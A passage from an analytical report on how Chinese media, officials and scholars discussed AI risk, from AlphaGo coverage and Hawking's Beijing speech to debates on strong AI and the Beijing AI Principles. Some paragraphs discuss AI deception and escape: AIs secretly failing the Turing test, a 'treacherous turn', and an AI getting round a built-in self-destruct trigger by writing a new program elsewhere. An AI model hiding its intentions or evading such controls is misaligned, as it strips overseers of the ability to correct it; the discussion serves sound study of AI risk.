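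A dispute over language and manners after the second game illustrates the role of pride. A reporter from CGTN, the English-language state news channel, asked Ke several quick questions in English, which overwhelmed the interpreter. Ke asked whether the reporter was Chinese or foreign, and said that a Chinese reporter should question a Chinese player in Chinese. CGTN apologised on Weibo, beginning with the word 谅解 ("please forgive us") three times. The reporter explained that English was the department's working language. According to Caixin's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ's Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017), the apology drew thousands of comments, most of them on small points such as how the interpreter might have coped, and some readers thought Ke had just been upset. A state channel had questioned the loser in public and then drawn more attention to the exchange by apologising,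 which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide his defeat.

Live coverage in particular may have been restricted because editors can check a report before they publish it but cannot check what a foreign executive or an emotional teenager will say on a live stream. Controls on online video were also tightening. Freedom House records that on 22 June the media regulator ordered Weibo and two other sites to stop streaming political and social material that broke state rules. Worry about live video could have added to the objection to Google, but it does not explain why written reports had to leave out the company's name.

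Fear of AI does little to explain the ban. The leaked order does not mention machines surpassing people, and the authorities did not suppress that subject elsewhere. Before the match, the state broadcaster CCTV showed Ke saying that he did not fear ridicule: "My fear is that my loss would represent the loss of something forever." On the first day, Caixin printed the view of Hu Yulin, a historian of science at Tsinghua University, that people should worry less about losing to machines than about being controlled by them. Hu meant that working hours, profit-seeking and government already follow a machine's logic, which is a milder claim than Bostrom's, but a nervous editor would have cut the sentence. The comments on mankind's failure stayed up long enough to collect thousands of likes. If censors had wanted to keep the public from seeing a machine beat the best human player, they would have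 had more reason to act in 2016, when the audience was far larger and the result more shocking.

The ban on live coverage at Wuzhen is weaker evidence for the cue-following hypothesis than it may seem. Officials restricted coverage of the most famous AI event in China, but the restrictions applied to Google and to live broadcasts. People could still discuss what the result meant for humanity on the day of the match.

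### Why Chinese newspapers found AlphaGo less threatening

Three researchers compared Chinese and American press coverage of AlphaGo and the Seoul match. They counted how often the articles used particular frames, then read them closely to see how the writers understood "human" and "machine". Chinese articles were more likely to frame AlphaGo as non-threatening, which the researchers attributed to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go.

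Cultural attachment to Go could have made AlphaGo's victories either easier or harder for Chinese people to accept. In imperial China, Go was one of the four arts that a scholar had to master, and people believed that it refined the player's mind. Someone who values the game for that reason loses little when a program plays it better, just as a good printer does not spoil calligraphy. An American reader who had never played was more likely to see Go only as the latest contest that a human had lost. But Moser and Shirky thought that Chinese people had more to lose than others when a foreign machine mastered the game. In Japan, where Go is also an old and serious art, the leading player, Iyama Yūta, called AlphaGo's first wins frightening.

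Press control is a rival explanation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports Van Noort's 2024 finding that state-aligned Chinese media consistently stressed national pride and optimism about AI and almost never framed it as a risk. A commentator in Sixth Tone writes that Chinese journalists rarely follow moves towards AI regulation before officials have announced a decision, while American reporters look for harm done by algorithms. The commentator attributes this partly to the media's role in China and partly to social context.

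Neither explanation can be ruled out for March 2016. The State Council did not ask the media to build a consensus in favour of AI until July 2017, but state-owned papers had long presented new technology as good news. The mahjong jokes suggest that many ordinary people were relaxed too, which supports the cultural explanation, although Xinhua selected some of the jokes. A simpler possibility is that Chinese reporters were calm because the losing player was Korean, not Chinese.

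Newspapers in Taiwan and South Korea would make a better comparison than American ones, because Go is part of the culture there too and journalists do not answer to propaganda officials. Culture would be the stronger explanation if the Taiwanese papers were as calm as the mainland ones, and press control would be if they sounded more like the American papers. Even then, the comparison would provide little evidence about views of extreme risk, because a reporter can see AlphaGo as a threat to jobs or human dignity without thinking about extinction.

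### The "Sputnik moment"

Many accounts credit the matches with changing Chinese policy. Quartz reported in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI, and whom the New York Times did not name, said the Go defeats had played a role in the ambitions of the State Council's new plan. Kai-Fu Lee calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race in 1957. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the same comparison for the Seoul match alone and adds that many of China's leading computer scientists had gone to watch it. Harvard's Belfer Center goes furthest, with an account drawn from Lee's book in which Xi Jinping reacts personally to the Go champion's defeat and then declares that China must lead in AI.

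Stronger claims about the defeats' influence have less evidence behind them. The two advisers said only that the defeats played a role. The excerpt from Lee's book describes the excitement of investors and founders in Beijing's technology district, where he worked, and does not mention Xi. Investors do seem to have responded strongly. Lee writes that Chinese venture capital made up 48 per cent of global AI venture funding in 2017, exceeding the American share for the first time.

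The timing also limits how much the Wuzhen match could have influenced the State Council's plan. The State Council finished the plan on 8 July, six weeks after Ke's last game, and a programme with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 across dozens of fields takes longer than that to draft. The Seoul match was early enough to influence the plan, but official interest in AI had other sources as well. Robin Li had proposed "China Brain" a year before Lee Sedol's match, and in February 2017 the state planning agency agreed to fund Baidu's deep-learning laboratory.

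Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden, thought the Sputnik story misread the plan. In *China's Plan to Lead in AI*, the commentary he and other analysts published with their English translation, he wrote that the plan read to him like a wish list, with some items included to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy, rather than a moonshot with one clear goal. His co-authors Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw it as the science ministry's attempt to stay relevant while private companies led the field. On this view, AlphaGo helped officials win support for a kind of plan they already knew how to write.

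The two readings are compatible if the matches created the urgency and the ministries supplied the contents of the policy. Both hold that officials concluded from the games that China had fallen behind. Sputnik frightened Americans because a rival had launched it, and the remedy was to build a better rocket. None of those who compare AlphaGo to Sputnik mentions an official who came away from the matches worried about controlling such machines.

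## Hawking's warnings to Chinese audiences, 2016–2018

The physicist Stephen Hawking opened a technology conference in Beijing with a warning that AI might destroy humanity, four weeks before Ke Jie played AlphaGo at Wuzhen. State media reported the warning, and Chinese websites published the whole speech. Hawking had given the BBC much the same warning on 2 December 2014, and China Daily had reported it within a day.

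### The BBC interview in China Daily

The BBC had asked Hawking about new software that helped him speak by predicting his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he answered that simple AI had proved very useful but that "full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race". He gave I. J. Good's argument that a machine as clever as a person would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, who evolve slowly, could not keep up. Hawking also knew the work of Bostrom's group, the Future of Humanity Institute, which noted that he had cited its research when he warned that dismissing the danger could be the "worst mistake in history".

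For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He thought people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", but said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than humans would help, ignore or destroy them.

China Daily ran the story twice. Its website for English learners published a bilingual version, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014). It translated "full artificial intelligence" as 人工智能的全盛时代, "the heyday of AI", which suggests a time when AI is everywhere rather than a machine that equals a person. The rest of the translation was accurate and included Hawking's reasoning. It kept Carpenter's reassurance but omitted his admission.

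The next day's China Daily carried a few lines from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) under the headline *Artificial intelligence 'could end human race'* (2014). AFP's longer version, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), explains how a machine might redesign itself and overtake people. China Daily cut that explanation but kept the warning about human extinction and a comparison with the *Terminator* films, which suggests that its editor did not consider the subject dangerous.

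### Millions of followers, about twenty posts

Hawking joined Weibo on 12 April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Xinhua's *Stephen Hawking's Weibo attracts 1.3 million followers in 8 hours* (2016) attributes his popularity to his work on the Big Bang, his perseverance with his disability and the long success of *A Brief History of Time* in Chinese bookshops. *Hawking joins Sina Weibo and is instant hit* (Cheng, 2016) reported more than 2 million followers within a day, and the investment news site PEdaily reported 3.5 million by 28 April. He had nearly 5 million when he died in March 2018, according to *'Uncle Hawking' draws nearly half-billion clicks from mourning Chinese* (2018).

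Guo's *Welcome to Sina Weibo, Stephen Hawking!* describes users who called Hawking godlike and addressed him with the respectful 您. One had cited him in school essays more than anyone else. Guo thought Hawking differed from the politicians and film stars on Weibo because he had no country to represent and no obvious business there. Hawking's team ran the account with a social media company and marked the posts that came from him personally.

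Few of Hawking's Weibo posts warned about AI. He had posted only about twenty times by November 2017, according to RADII's *Stephen Hawking and Chinese Pop Superstar Karry Wang Discuss Alien Immigration*. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), the science ministry's newspaper, reported his announcement of a 100-million-dollar project to send stamp-sized probes to the nearest star system. He also answered a user's question about the philosopher Zhuangzi, who wondered whether he was a man dreaming of being a butterfly or a butterfly dreaming of being a man, and he wished students luck on the university entrance exam. In November 2017 he replied to the pop singer Wang Junkai, who had asked how people should prepare to move to other planets. A Tencent student contest sponsored that exchange.

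None of the press reports on Hawking's Weibo account mentions a post about AI. The account made him more familiar to young Chinese people, but they got his warnings about AI from news reports and the Beijing speech. The press was willing to report his predictions of catastrophe. China Daily's *Hawking lauds Chinese pop star for space question* (2017) repeated his prediction that humanity would have to leave Earth within 600 years, before rising energy use turned the planet into a "ball of fire".

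### The Beijing speech, April 2017

The Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) is a trade fair run by a Beijing company, 长城会 (Great Wall Club). The company's founder and its chief executive visited Hawking in Britain in early April 2017, according to *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017). He recorded a speech for them, which the audience watched on a big screen on 27 April. The online magazine Zhishifenzi (知识分子, "The Intellectual") published the full English and Chinese texts on 5 May. One of the magazine's three founders, the neuroscientist Lu Bai, had told the Boao Forum a month earlier that AI would "absolutely not" replace people.

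Hawking told the conference that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He argued that a computer can achieve anything a biological brain can, so computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. His premise supports the claim about matching, but to show that computers can exceed human intelligence, he also needed a reason to think the brain is not the upper limit. AlphaGo, which he mentioned later as a sign of things to come, provides such a reason only for the game of Go.

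Hawking repeated the BBC passage about machines that redesign themselves, then added that AI might one day have "a will of its own" that clashed with what people want. The phrase is unfortunate because it suggests a machine that wakes up and turns against people, which Chinese executives were already telling audiences not to fear. Hawking had put the point better while answering questions on Reddit in October 2015, when he wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence" (World Economic Forum, *Stephen Hawking*, 2015). An AI could harm people without hating them, just as someone who builds a dam can flood an ants' nest without hating the ants.

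Later in the speech, Hawking said the long-term worry was losing control of superintelligences that "do not act in accordance with human wishes". He thought existing tools could not prevent this, including reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and utility functions, which assign a score to each outcome. He did not explain why they fall short, though Russell's point that people may supply the wrong objectives applies to both. He called for more research on the problem and described the open letter on safe AI that he and Elon Musk had signed in 2015.

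Elsewhere Hawking blurred the difference between machines that nobody can stop and weapons that people choose to use. When he repeated that full AI could end the human race, he gave the use of autonomous weapons as his example and went on to mention the world's 14,000 nuclear warheads. He then apologised for possibly having frightened everyone.

Some of the speech's most quotable lines came from other people. Carpenter had told the BBC that people might be "infinitely helped" by a cleverer machine, "ignored by it and sidelined, or conceivably destroyed by it". The speech includes this almost word for word, without his name. The sentence about clever machines that would "swiftly destroy millions of jobs" comes from the BBC's own reporter. Hawking did answer Carpenter's more hopeful remark, saying that others believed people could control the pace of technology for a decently long time, but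 that he was "not so sure".

After the speech he took eight questions.

| Who asked | Question | Hawking's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, investor | How can anyone restrain internet giants that profit from users' data? | Ban the use of personal information. Quantum encryption would help, but the security services would object |
| Fu Sheng, head of Cheetah Mobile | Is the soul a quantum state, or something in a higher dimension? | Brains and computers do not differ in essence. The soul is a Christian idea and the afterlife a fairy story |
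| Zhang Yaqin, president of Baidu | What comes after data-driven computing and AI as a way of understanding the universe? | A quantum theory that includes gravity |
| Zhang Shoucheng, Stanford physicist | Which human achievements would you describe to aliens on the back of an envelope? | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's Last Theorem |
| The host | Which three books should technology leaders read? | They should write books, not read them |
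| A Weibo user | What should everyone do, and never do? | Try to understand as much as possible, and never give up |
| A Weibo user | What will drive the next revolution? | Computer science, including AI, but "we must make sure we control AI not it us" |
| Hu Haiquan, musician and investor | Apart from an asteroid, could some insoluble disaster wipe out humanity? | Overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water threaten it, but people can solve them all |

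Nobody asked how a machine might escape control or what could prevent it. Lee came closest, but said only that restraining people was harder than restraining AI. Hawking left AI off his list when Hu asked about extinction, an odd omission so soon after the speech. But in his answer to the second Weibo user, Hawking made the same demand that Xi Jinping would make in October 2023, that people must stay in control of AI. Chinese websites printed the answer in Chinese and English almost three months before the State Council's AI plan.

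### What the retelling changed

The Chinese text came from the organisers' WeChat account and is more alarming than the English. Hawking said that AI might "conceivably" destroy people, but the Chinese text says 很可能, "very probably". AI that would "take off on its own" becomes AI that has "broken free of its restraints" (脱离束缚), and machines scorn people rather than ignore them. Hawking suggested that everyone should perhaps "stop for a moment" and study AI's benefits to society as well as its abilities. In the Chinese text, he suggests that research should pause so that its focus can move from abilities to benefits.

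Haste probably caused these changes. The English transcript beside the translation has "days topic" where Hawking must have said "dystopic", and the Chinese asks whether "such topics nowadays" will become reality. Haste may also explain the translation of "security services" as 安全服务, which sounds like something a company sells rather than the police or intelligence agencies. But a cautious translator might have chosen the same words.

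The next day CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel, published *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017). The article quotes the passage on machines that redesign themselves and reports that the speech started heated discussion among academics at the fair. It then quotes Lee, who conceded that AI might one day destroy humans but thought this was far off, and turned to wealth, jobs and the conduct of companies. CGTN itself argued that AI was still "weak" and only heading towards "strong", "so that we do not yet think about the potential threats". This does not answer Hawking's point that researchers should think about the threats beforehand.

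China Daily quoted no one who disagreed with Hawking. *Hawking highlights huge risks from AI* (Ma, 2017) opened with HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and suggested that such a machine might be closer than readers thought. Ma reported that other participants shared Hawking's views, though the examples were about jobs and privacy. The article also attributed the warning about clever machines and millions of lost jobs to Lee, whom CGTN had just quoted against Hawking. That sentence came from a BBC reporter and had earlier been attributed to Hawking. Ma did print the remark about the security services. China Daily is a state newspaper, but it mainly addresses foreigners.

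Foreign coverage was no more respectful. ZDNet's *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI* also cited Lee, along with the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thought the serious risk was people misusing digital technology. His concern is compatible with Hawking's, since people can misuse weak machines and also lose control of more powerful ones.

It is unclear how many people saw the speech. In Huanqiu's *诠释5G“新内涵”GMIC开启2019年“超序之美* (2019), the organisers claimed that it had reached a record 100 million people, but they were promoting their next conference and did not explain the figure.

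### "Prudent or alarmist?"

Hawking died on 14 March 2018. Within hours, according to CGTN's *Stephen Hawking*, a Weibo hashtag about his death had more than 300 million reads. Six days later Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times*, carried an article from the technology site Huxiu. Its headline asked whether Hawking's "AI threat theory" was prudent or alarmist (未雨绸缪还是危言耸听). The Chinese version of the Beijing speech had used the same word for "alarmist", 危言耸听, in saying that the 2015 open letter was not alarmist.

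The article begins with Hawking's statement that AI might destroy humanity, but is mostly about employment. It compares AI with the computers of the 1970s, which spread through American offices while productivity grew more slowly than before. It describes a similar pattern in China, where growth in labour productivity fell from 9.02 per cent in 2009 to 6.85 per cent in 2017 although AI was booming. The article concludes that AI was not yet changing the economy enough to cause mass unemployment, and predicts that its full effect will take decades, as the effect of electric motors did.

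This does not address Hawking's warning, though it may be sound economics. Slow productivity growth shows that companies have not yet reorganised around a technology, but it is little evidence of what a machine could do once it can improve itself.

In its boldest passage, the article says that people have always held political power, whatever the system of government, but that a "super AI" with self-awareness and emotions, if one arose, might well take over administrative power, threatening the authority and legitimacy of human rule and perhaps human survival. It mentions the State Council's plan only as support for the industry. It does not say whether Hawking was right, but predicts that the answer will become clear in thirty years.

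### How much his fame protected him

William Wang had dismissed Urban as a politics graduate with a commercial blog. Hawking was not an AI researcher either, but articles that disagreed with him still treated him with respect. His fame also explains why a trade fair opened with his talk on human extinction and state media gave it a headline. A Chinese lecturer giving the same talk would probably not have received the opening slot or the headline.

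People did not seem to need Hawking's fame to be allowed to raise these risks, because less famous people with jobs in China said similar things without trouble. In June 2014, three years before the AI plan, the ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, asked two Chinese researchers about Hawking's comment on an American comedy show that AI could become a real danger. Wu Xinyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences disagreed, at least for the near future, because machines lacked human creativity. But Zhao Shuying, who directed an institute for AI and robotics at Northeastern University in Shenyang, agreed with Hawking that people would lose a war with robots. She thought machines that matched human intelligence overall were not very far off.

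Hawking's fame did not ensure that Chinese media reported his warnings in full. When he opened a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he listed among AI's dangers "powerful autonomous weapons, or new ways for the few to oppress the many", and then economic disruption, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Science and Technology Daily reported his warnings about weapons, economic disruption, AI developing a will that conflicts with ours, and the possible end of civilisation, but left out oppression. The omission may have been deliberate, since the newspaper kept the items immediately before and after it, though a reporter short of space could have dropped any item.

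The Beijing speech also omits the clause warning that a few people might use machines to oppress the rest, although it reuses the sentences that follow the clause in the Cambridge text. Hawking's team may have removed it out of tact, or the organisers may have asked them to. The Beijing audience did hear the warning that machines might destroy them.

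## Scholars' dispute over strong AI in journals and state newspapers

Hawking had asked for more research on controlling AI. Ten weeks after his Beijing speech, the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan went further and told a Shanghai audience that people should stop some technologies at the source. Jiang, who headed the school of the history of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, spoke at a debate that the Party-run newspaper 文汇报 (Wenhui Bao) organised for more than 300 listeners on 8 July 2017, the day the State Council finished its AI plan. 文汇报 printed the exchange on 18 July, two days before the plan's release.

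The other three scholars on stage were Wei Hui, a Fudan University computer scientist who had given the opening lecture; Lin Longnian, who studied the brain at East China Normal University; and the Fudan sociologist Yu Hai, who moderated.

Jiang first said that AI specialists answer worries about unemployment by promising new occupations, but also predict that AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of all jobs. He asked whether the new occupations would be among the 90 per cent. He argued that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity. Yu said that existence is the highest principle for human society, so a technology that led to extinction would violate it. Lin gave a 50 per cent chance that people would wipe out the machines and a 50 per cent chance that the machines would wipe out people. Jiang asked why anyone would build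 the machines at those odds.

His argument is incomplete because unemployment could cause riots, but a machine takeover also requires a machine with the ability and a reason to act against people. Jiang came closer to describing such a machine when he suggested that AIs with bad intentions might secretly agree to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to avoid alarming people. This resembles Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them.

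### Raising a tiger

Jiang compared AI research to raising a tiger. He thought it more logical to consider the danger before deciding whether to raise the tiger than to take comfort in its being small and a long way from eating anyone. Wei answered that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether a thing can be done. For example, he said, a driverless car might learn the state of a traffic light from a website instead of a camera. A hacker could then change the signal and cause a crash, but a designer who had never tried the method would still want to try it.

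The comparison assumes that AI will grow into something like a tiger, which is the point in dispute. It is sound about timing, though, because stopping is easiest when researchers see the least reason to stop, as Wei's reply confirmed.

Lin's main objection was that if China stopped, American and British scientists would speed up, and China would be as backward and as easily beaten as it had been a century earlier. Jiang, who wanted restrictions more than any other speaker, conceded much of this and did not ask China to stop alone. He said Einstein had supported the atomic bomb because Nazi Germany might build one, and had called for a ban on nuclear weapons late in life. In a new book, Jiang had separated disputed technologies that nobody needs from those that a country has to pursue for the time being, and he put AI in the second group. He thought China should approach military AI as it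 had once approached its own nuclear weapons.

Lin shows why one country cannot easily stop alone, but says little about whether several could stop together. Later in the debate, Yu and Wei cited the laws on cloning as an example of restraint. The comparison with the bomb also fails if the machine escapes control, because a government decides when to use its bombs, while an uncontrollable machine would be useless even to the country that built it first.

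Wei wanted a law on AI like those on cloning, and said researchers might have to hold back once they began to simulate human consciousness. He cited two Hollywood films, *I, Robot* and *A.I.*, in support. The proposal is concrete but puts the limit in the wrong place, because there is no agreed test for consciousness and his own traffic-light example involved harm without it. Lin replied almost immediately that conscious robots would be a major field of research and that countries would certainly invest heavily in it.

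Jiang said that local governments should not encourage factories to install robots only to cut costs. Answering audience questions, which 文汇报 printed the next day, he warned that people without work would have unlimited time to build up discontent, which could endanger social stability. In the debate, Yu had applied Marx's theory of alienation to science, which he said could betray and injure its makers. Two days after the newspaper printed that remark, the cabinet published a phrase about "robot alienation" without explaining it.

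### Who counted as worried

The other scholarly account of the dispute that month, in the science association's journal 科技导报, divided opinion differently, placing Kai-Fu Lee with Musk and Hawking on the worried side and quoting mostly Chinese academics on the reassuring side. Wang Feiyue and Yi Jianqiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had told People's Daily on 10 July that AI was a new kind of tool and that workers would change roles, because people would still have to monitor the machines. Deng Zhidong attributed AlphaGo's success to data from tens of millions of games and saw no sign in it that machines were surpassing human intelligence. The American engineer John Cioffi, known as the father of DSL broadband, had told a conference in China that nobody needed to worry yet.

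Lee did not belong with Musk and Hawking, because he feared unemployment, not extinction. The article named no Chinese scholar who feared for humanity, although Jiang had made his case in Shanghai earlier that month. Readers could easily have concluded that only foreigners had this fear.

A different worry had appeared a year earlier, in a June 2016 essay on the website of 人民论坛 (*People's Tribune*), a magazine that belongs to People's Daily. The essay argued that existing machines were tools and could run out of control only in the way aircraft or dams do. The real problem, it said, was to prevent a few people from using technology to damage the freedom and dignity of others in less visible ways. Science and Technology Daily left out a similar warning about oppression when it reported Hawking's Cambridge speech. Since a Party magazine's website carried the idea, a general ban seems a less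 likely reason for the omission.

### Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun

The China Computer Federation's magazine, which had printed William Wang's attack on Urban in 2015, carried a more equal exchange in early 2018. Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, one of China's best-known machine-learning researchers, wrote 关于强人工智能 ("On Strong AI"). Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied in the next issue with 也谈强人工智能 ("Also on Strong AI").

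Zhou, an AI researcher, used "strong AI" in its strict sense, for a machine with a mind and consciousness of its own. He had long distinguished strong from weak AI, and *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports his view that current research was mainly on the weak kind. In 2018 he argued that mainstream researchers had never been working towards strong AI and that their methods would not produce it automatically. He added that serious researchers should not touch strong AI even if it were possible, a tighter restriction than Jiang's.

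Zhou repeated his reasons at a forum of Chinese scientists, which Weijie Zhao (2022) recorded in *Inspired, but not mimicking* for the journal *National Science Review*. He said computer scientists want tools that obey and help people, so they have no need to create conscious organisms that "may disobey or even take the place of human beings". He compared AI to aircraft, which were inspired by birds but fly in their own way.

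Zhou's colleagues give up nothing under his ban, because it covers only work that he believes they are not doing. Like Wei, he treats consciousness as the source of danger. His comparison with aircraft can be used against him, since aircraft outfly birds without resembling them, and a machine might plan better than people without having a mind like theirs. Mainstream methods have since produced systems with broad abilities. Nobody has shown that these systems are conscious, so Zhou's claim about strong AI as he defined it has not been refuted, but it covers less of the danger than it seemed to in 2018.

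Huang thought people could and should build strong AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, in the newsletter logogram, traces his reasoning to a 2015 article on a "superbrain". He saw no fundamental barrier to matching the human brain by imitating it, either in hardware or in a simulation. Such a machine would be faster than a brain and could run without rest, work with any number of others and improve itself. Huang expected to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humans, though he admitted nobody yet knew whether people would meet "angels or devils".

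If the brain is a physical system, it is reasonable to think that a machine could match it, but the practical difficulty is enormous. Gu Yong, a neuroscientist at the 2022 forum, said the brain has 86 billion neurons with as many as 1,000 connections each, and he did not expect anyone to map them within 50 or 100 years. Huang's hope about character is even weaker, because a machine that copied the human brain would probably copy its rivalry and narrow-mindedness too, and extra speed would not remove them.

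Participants in the forum disagreed. The psychologist Fu Xiaolan argued that machines might need self-consciousness to live and work among people. The forum's chairman, Lin Huimin, said that computers cannot extend their own abilities, because nobody can build a program that writes programs for every possible requirement. That limit is real, but human programmers cannot meet every requirement either, and a machine would not need to do so to improve itself.

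Both views had advocates among the scientists who briefed China's leaders. Tan Tieniu, who told the forum that general AI was "neither possible nor necessary", had lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Gao Wen of Peking University was the expert who addressed the Politburo's study session that October, according to DigiChina. Three years later, Gao wrote a paper with Huang and five others on the safety risks of strong AI.

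That paper, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Gao, Huang and their colleagues warned that strong AI might pose major risks to humanity because of uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable autonomous consciousness. They proposed assessing a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. One remedy was 动机选择, "motivation selection", Bostrom's term for building a system with the right motives. The details are less convincing. As logogram points out, they recommended using evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many variants and discard the rest, to give machines human values. They then called this extremely difficult and fell back on copying the whole brain. Still, Gao, who had lectured Xi Jinping on AI, co-wrote this warning about losing control of it two years before Xi said anything similar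 in public.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, told the government-backed internet conference at Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI. He said they had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence, but it had happened while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He was referring to the unpredictability of neural networks and the fraud that fake videos make possible, which are much smaller dangers than those Bostrom described.

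### A successor to humanity

The philosophers asked what it would mean for something to replace people. Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is best known for his political theory of 天下 ("all under heaven"), a world order that includes every country. Jeff Ding's *The Bostrom of China* introduced Zhao's essay on AI to English readers in 2018. Zhao distinguished near-term worries, including driverless cars, unemployment and weapons, from the long-term worry of superintelligence, which he regarded as a threat to human existence.

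Zhao set out conditions for surviving superintelligence. One was energy so abundant that people and machines would not compete for it. This would remove one motive for conflict, but a machine with an unlimited goal, such as calculating ever more digits of pi in Bostrom's example, could use any amount of energy. Conflict might also still arise if people wanted to switch the machine off.

He also wanted a built-in bomb that would destroy any AI that tried to rewrite its own program. If it worked, this would block the self-improvement that I. J. Good's argument depends on. But an AI could leave its own program alone and write a better one elsewhere, and the builders would have to hope that an AI smarter than they were did not find a way around the trigger.

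Zhao's political condition was the all-under-heaven system. It is the most direct reply to Lin Longnian, because countries that belonged to one order would have less reason to race. But rivals would have to create that system before any of them built the machine, and Lin argued that they do not trust one another enough to slow down.

Zhao later expanded his views into a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, which the state-owned Commercial Press published in 2022. In a review of the book, Xuejian Zhou mentions the common opinion that Chinese philosophy might struggle with the questions AI raises.

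He Huaihong, who taught ethics at Peking University, published a series of articles on AI in 2017 and 2018 in 探索与争鸣 (*Exploration and Free Views*), a journal of Shanghai's federation of social science associations. He argued that people's power over things had grown much faster than their power over themselves, and that superintelligence could end human dominance on Earth. He doubted that engineers could give machines a complete set of human-friendly values. He preferred to limit what machines could do, above all their capacity for violence, and to keep them specialised.

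Unlike Wei's and Zhou's limits, this one does not depend on detecting consciousness. Its weakness is that a general system is worth more than a specialised one, so He needed someone with the power to make companies give up the extra value. His premise that people are bad at restraining themselves is a reason to doubt that anyone would force companies to do so.

Other scholars were more hopeful about what might come after present-day humans. The Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa accepted that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate people. But in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019), he argued that people raise their own intellectual abilities by making AI, and should now consciously direct their own evolution. He disliked the common tendency to deny that human nature is changing and to despair of the future.

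His optimism depends on people improving as fast as their machines. Better tools let people do more, but they do not make people as capable as a tool that can work without them. If people keep up by merging with machines, the result may be the successor to humanity that others feared. Jiang had already called such a merger a gentle way of eliminating humans.

Yuan Wei gave a more orthodox answer in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings*, applying historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society organises production shapes the rest of its life. On this view, the benefits and risks of AI come from how people use it, which depends on the mode of production. This works well for unemployment and inequality, which depend on who owns the machines. But it does not help with a machine that its owners cannot control, because that would be as dangerous to a socialist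 state as to a private company.

### The Beijing AI Principles

Some of these ideas appeared in the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) issued in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. One clause, headed "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and calls for strategic designs to ensure that AI remains beneficial to society and nature. Another calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

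The long-term clause does not call for a halt to research or describe the risks, but it presents superintelligence as a subject that deserves study, which no Chinese leader had done. The companies behind it included Baidu, whose former chief scientist had compared worrying about such risks to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The principles were official only in a limited sense. BAAI is a non-profit body that opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city of Beijing. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, counts the principles among three "government-backed" documents on AI ethics, but later describes them as a private-sector text with government endorsement. The principles carry no penalties. Three weeks after they were published, the state's expert committee issued eight principles of its own. The last asked for continued research on the risks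 of "more advanced" AI in future, without using the word superintelligence.

The lead author, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, added a principle of "optimizing symbiosis" (优化共生) between people and AI. He told an interviewer that principles centred only on humans were short-sighted, because future AI might become conscious or deserve moral consideration, and people would have to change too. He later proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Some governments' representatives objected to the word "harmony", and the version that all 193 member states adopted uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

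The idea of symbiosis states an aim but not how to reach it, since living together also depends on the machines' goals. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence* is more careless on this point. It suggests that the influence of Confucian harmony could allow carbon-based and silicon-based intelligence to coexist in China, but a machine built there would not be Confucian unless someone knew how to make it so.

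### What academics wrote and believed

Zhu examined 262 articles on AI ethics from leading Chinese social science journals between 2011 and 2020. The most common concerns were privacy (99 mentions), inequality (95) and threats to human agency (88). The last category includes the singularity, but also marriage to an AI and the question of whether a machine can be a moral agent, so the number of articles about extinction is far below 88. AlphaGo was the most frequently cited case, with 28 mentions. More articles referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (37) than to the principles of the state's expert committee (21).

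Almost all of this literature appeared after the cabinet called for research on AI ethics in 2017. Of the 328 articles that Zhu's search first returned, 289 dated from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only three from earlier years. This growth fits the cue-following hypothesis, although a simultaneous worldwide boom in AI ethics would also explain much of it. Zhu searched only for the phrase "AI ethics", which would miss articles that discussed superintelligence or strong AI without using it.

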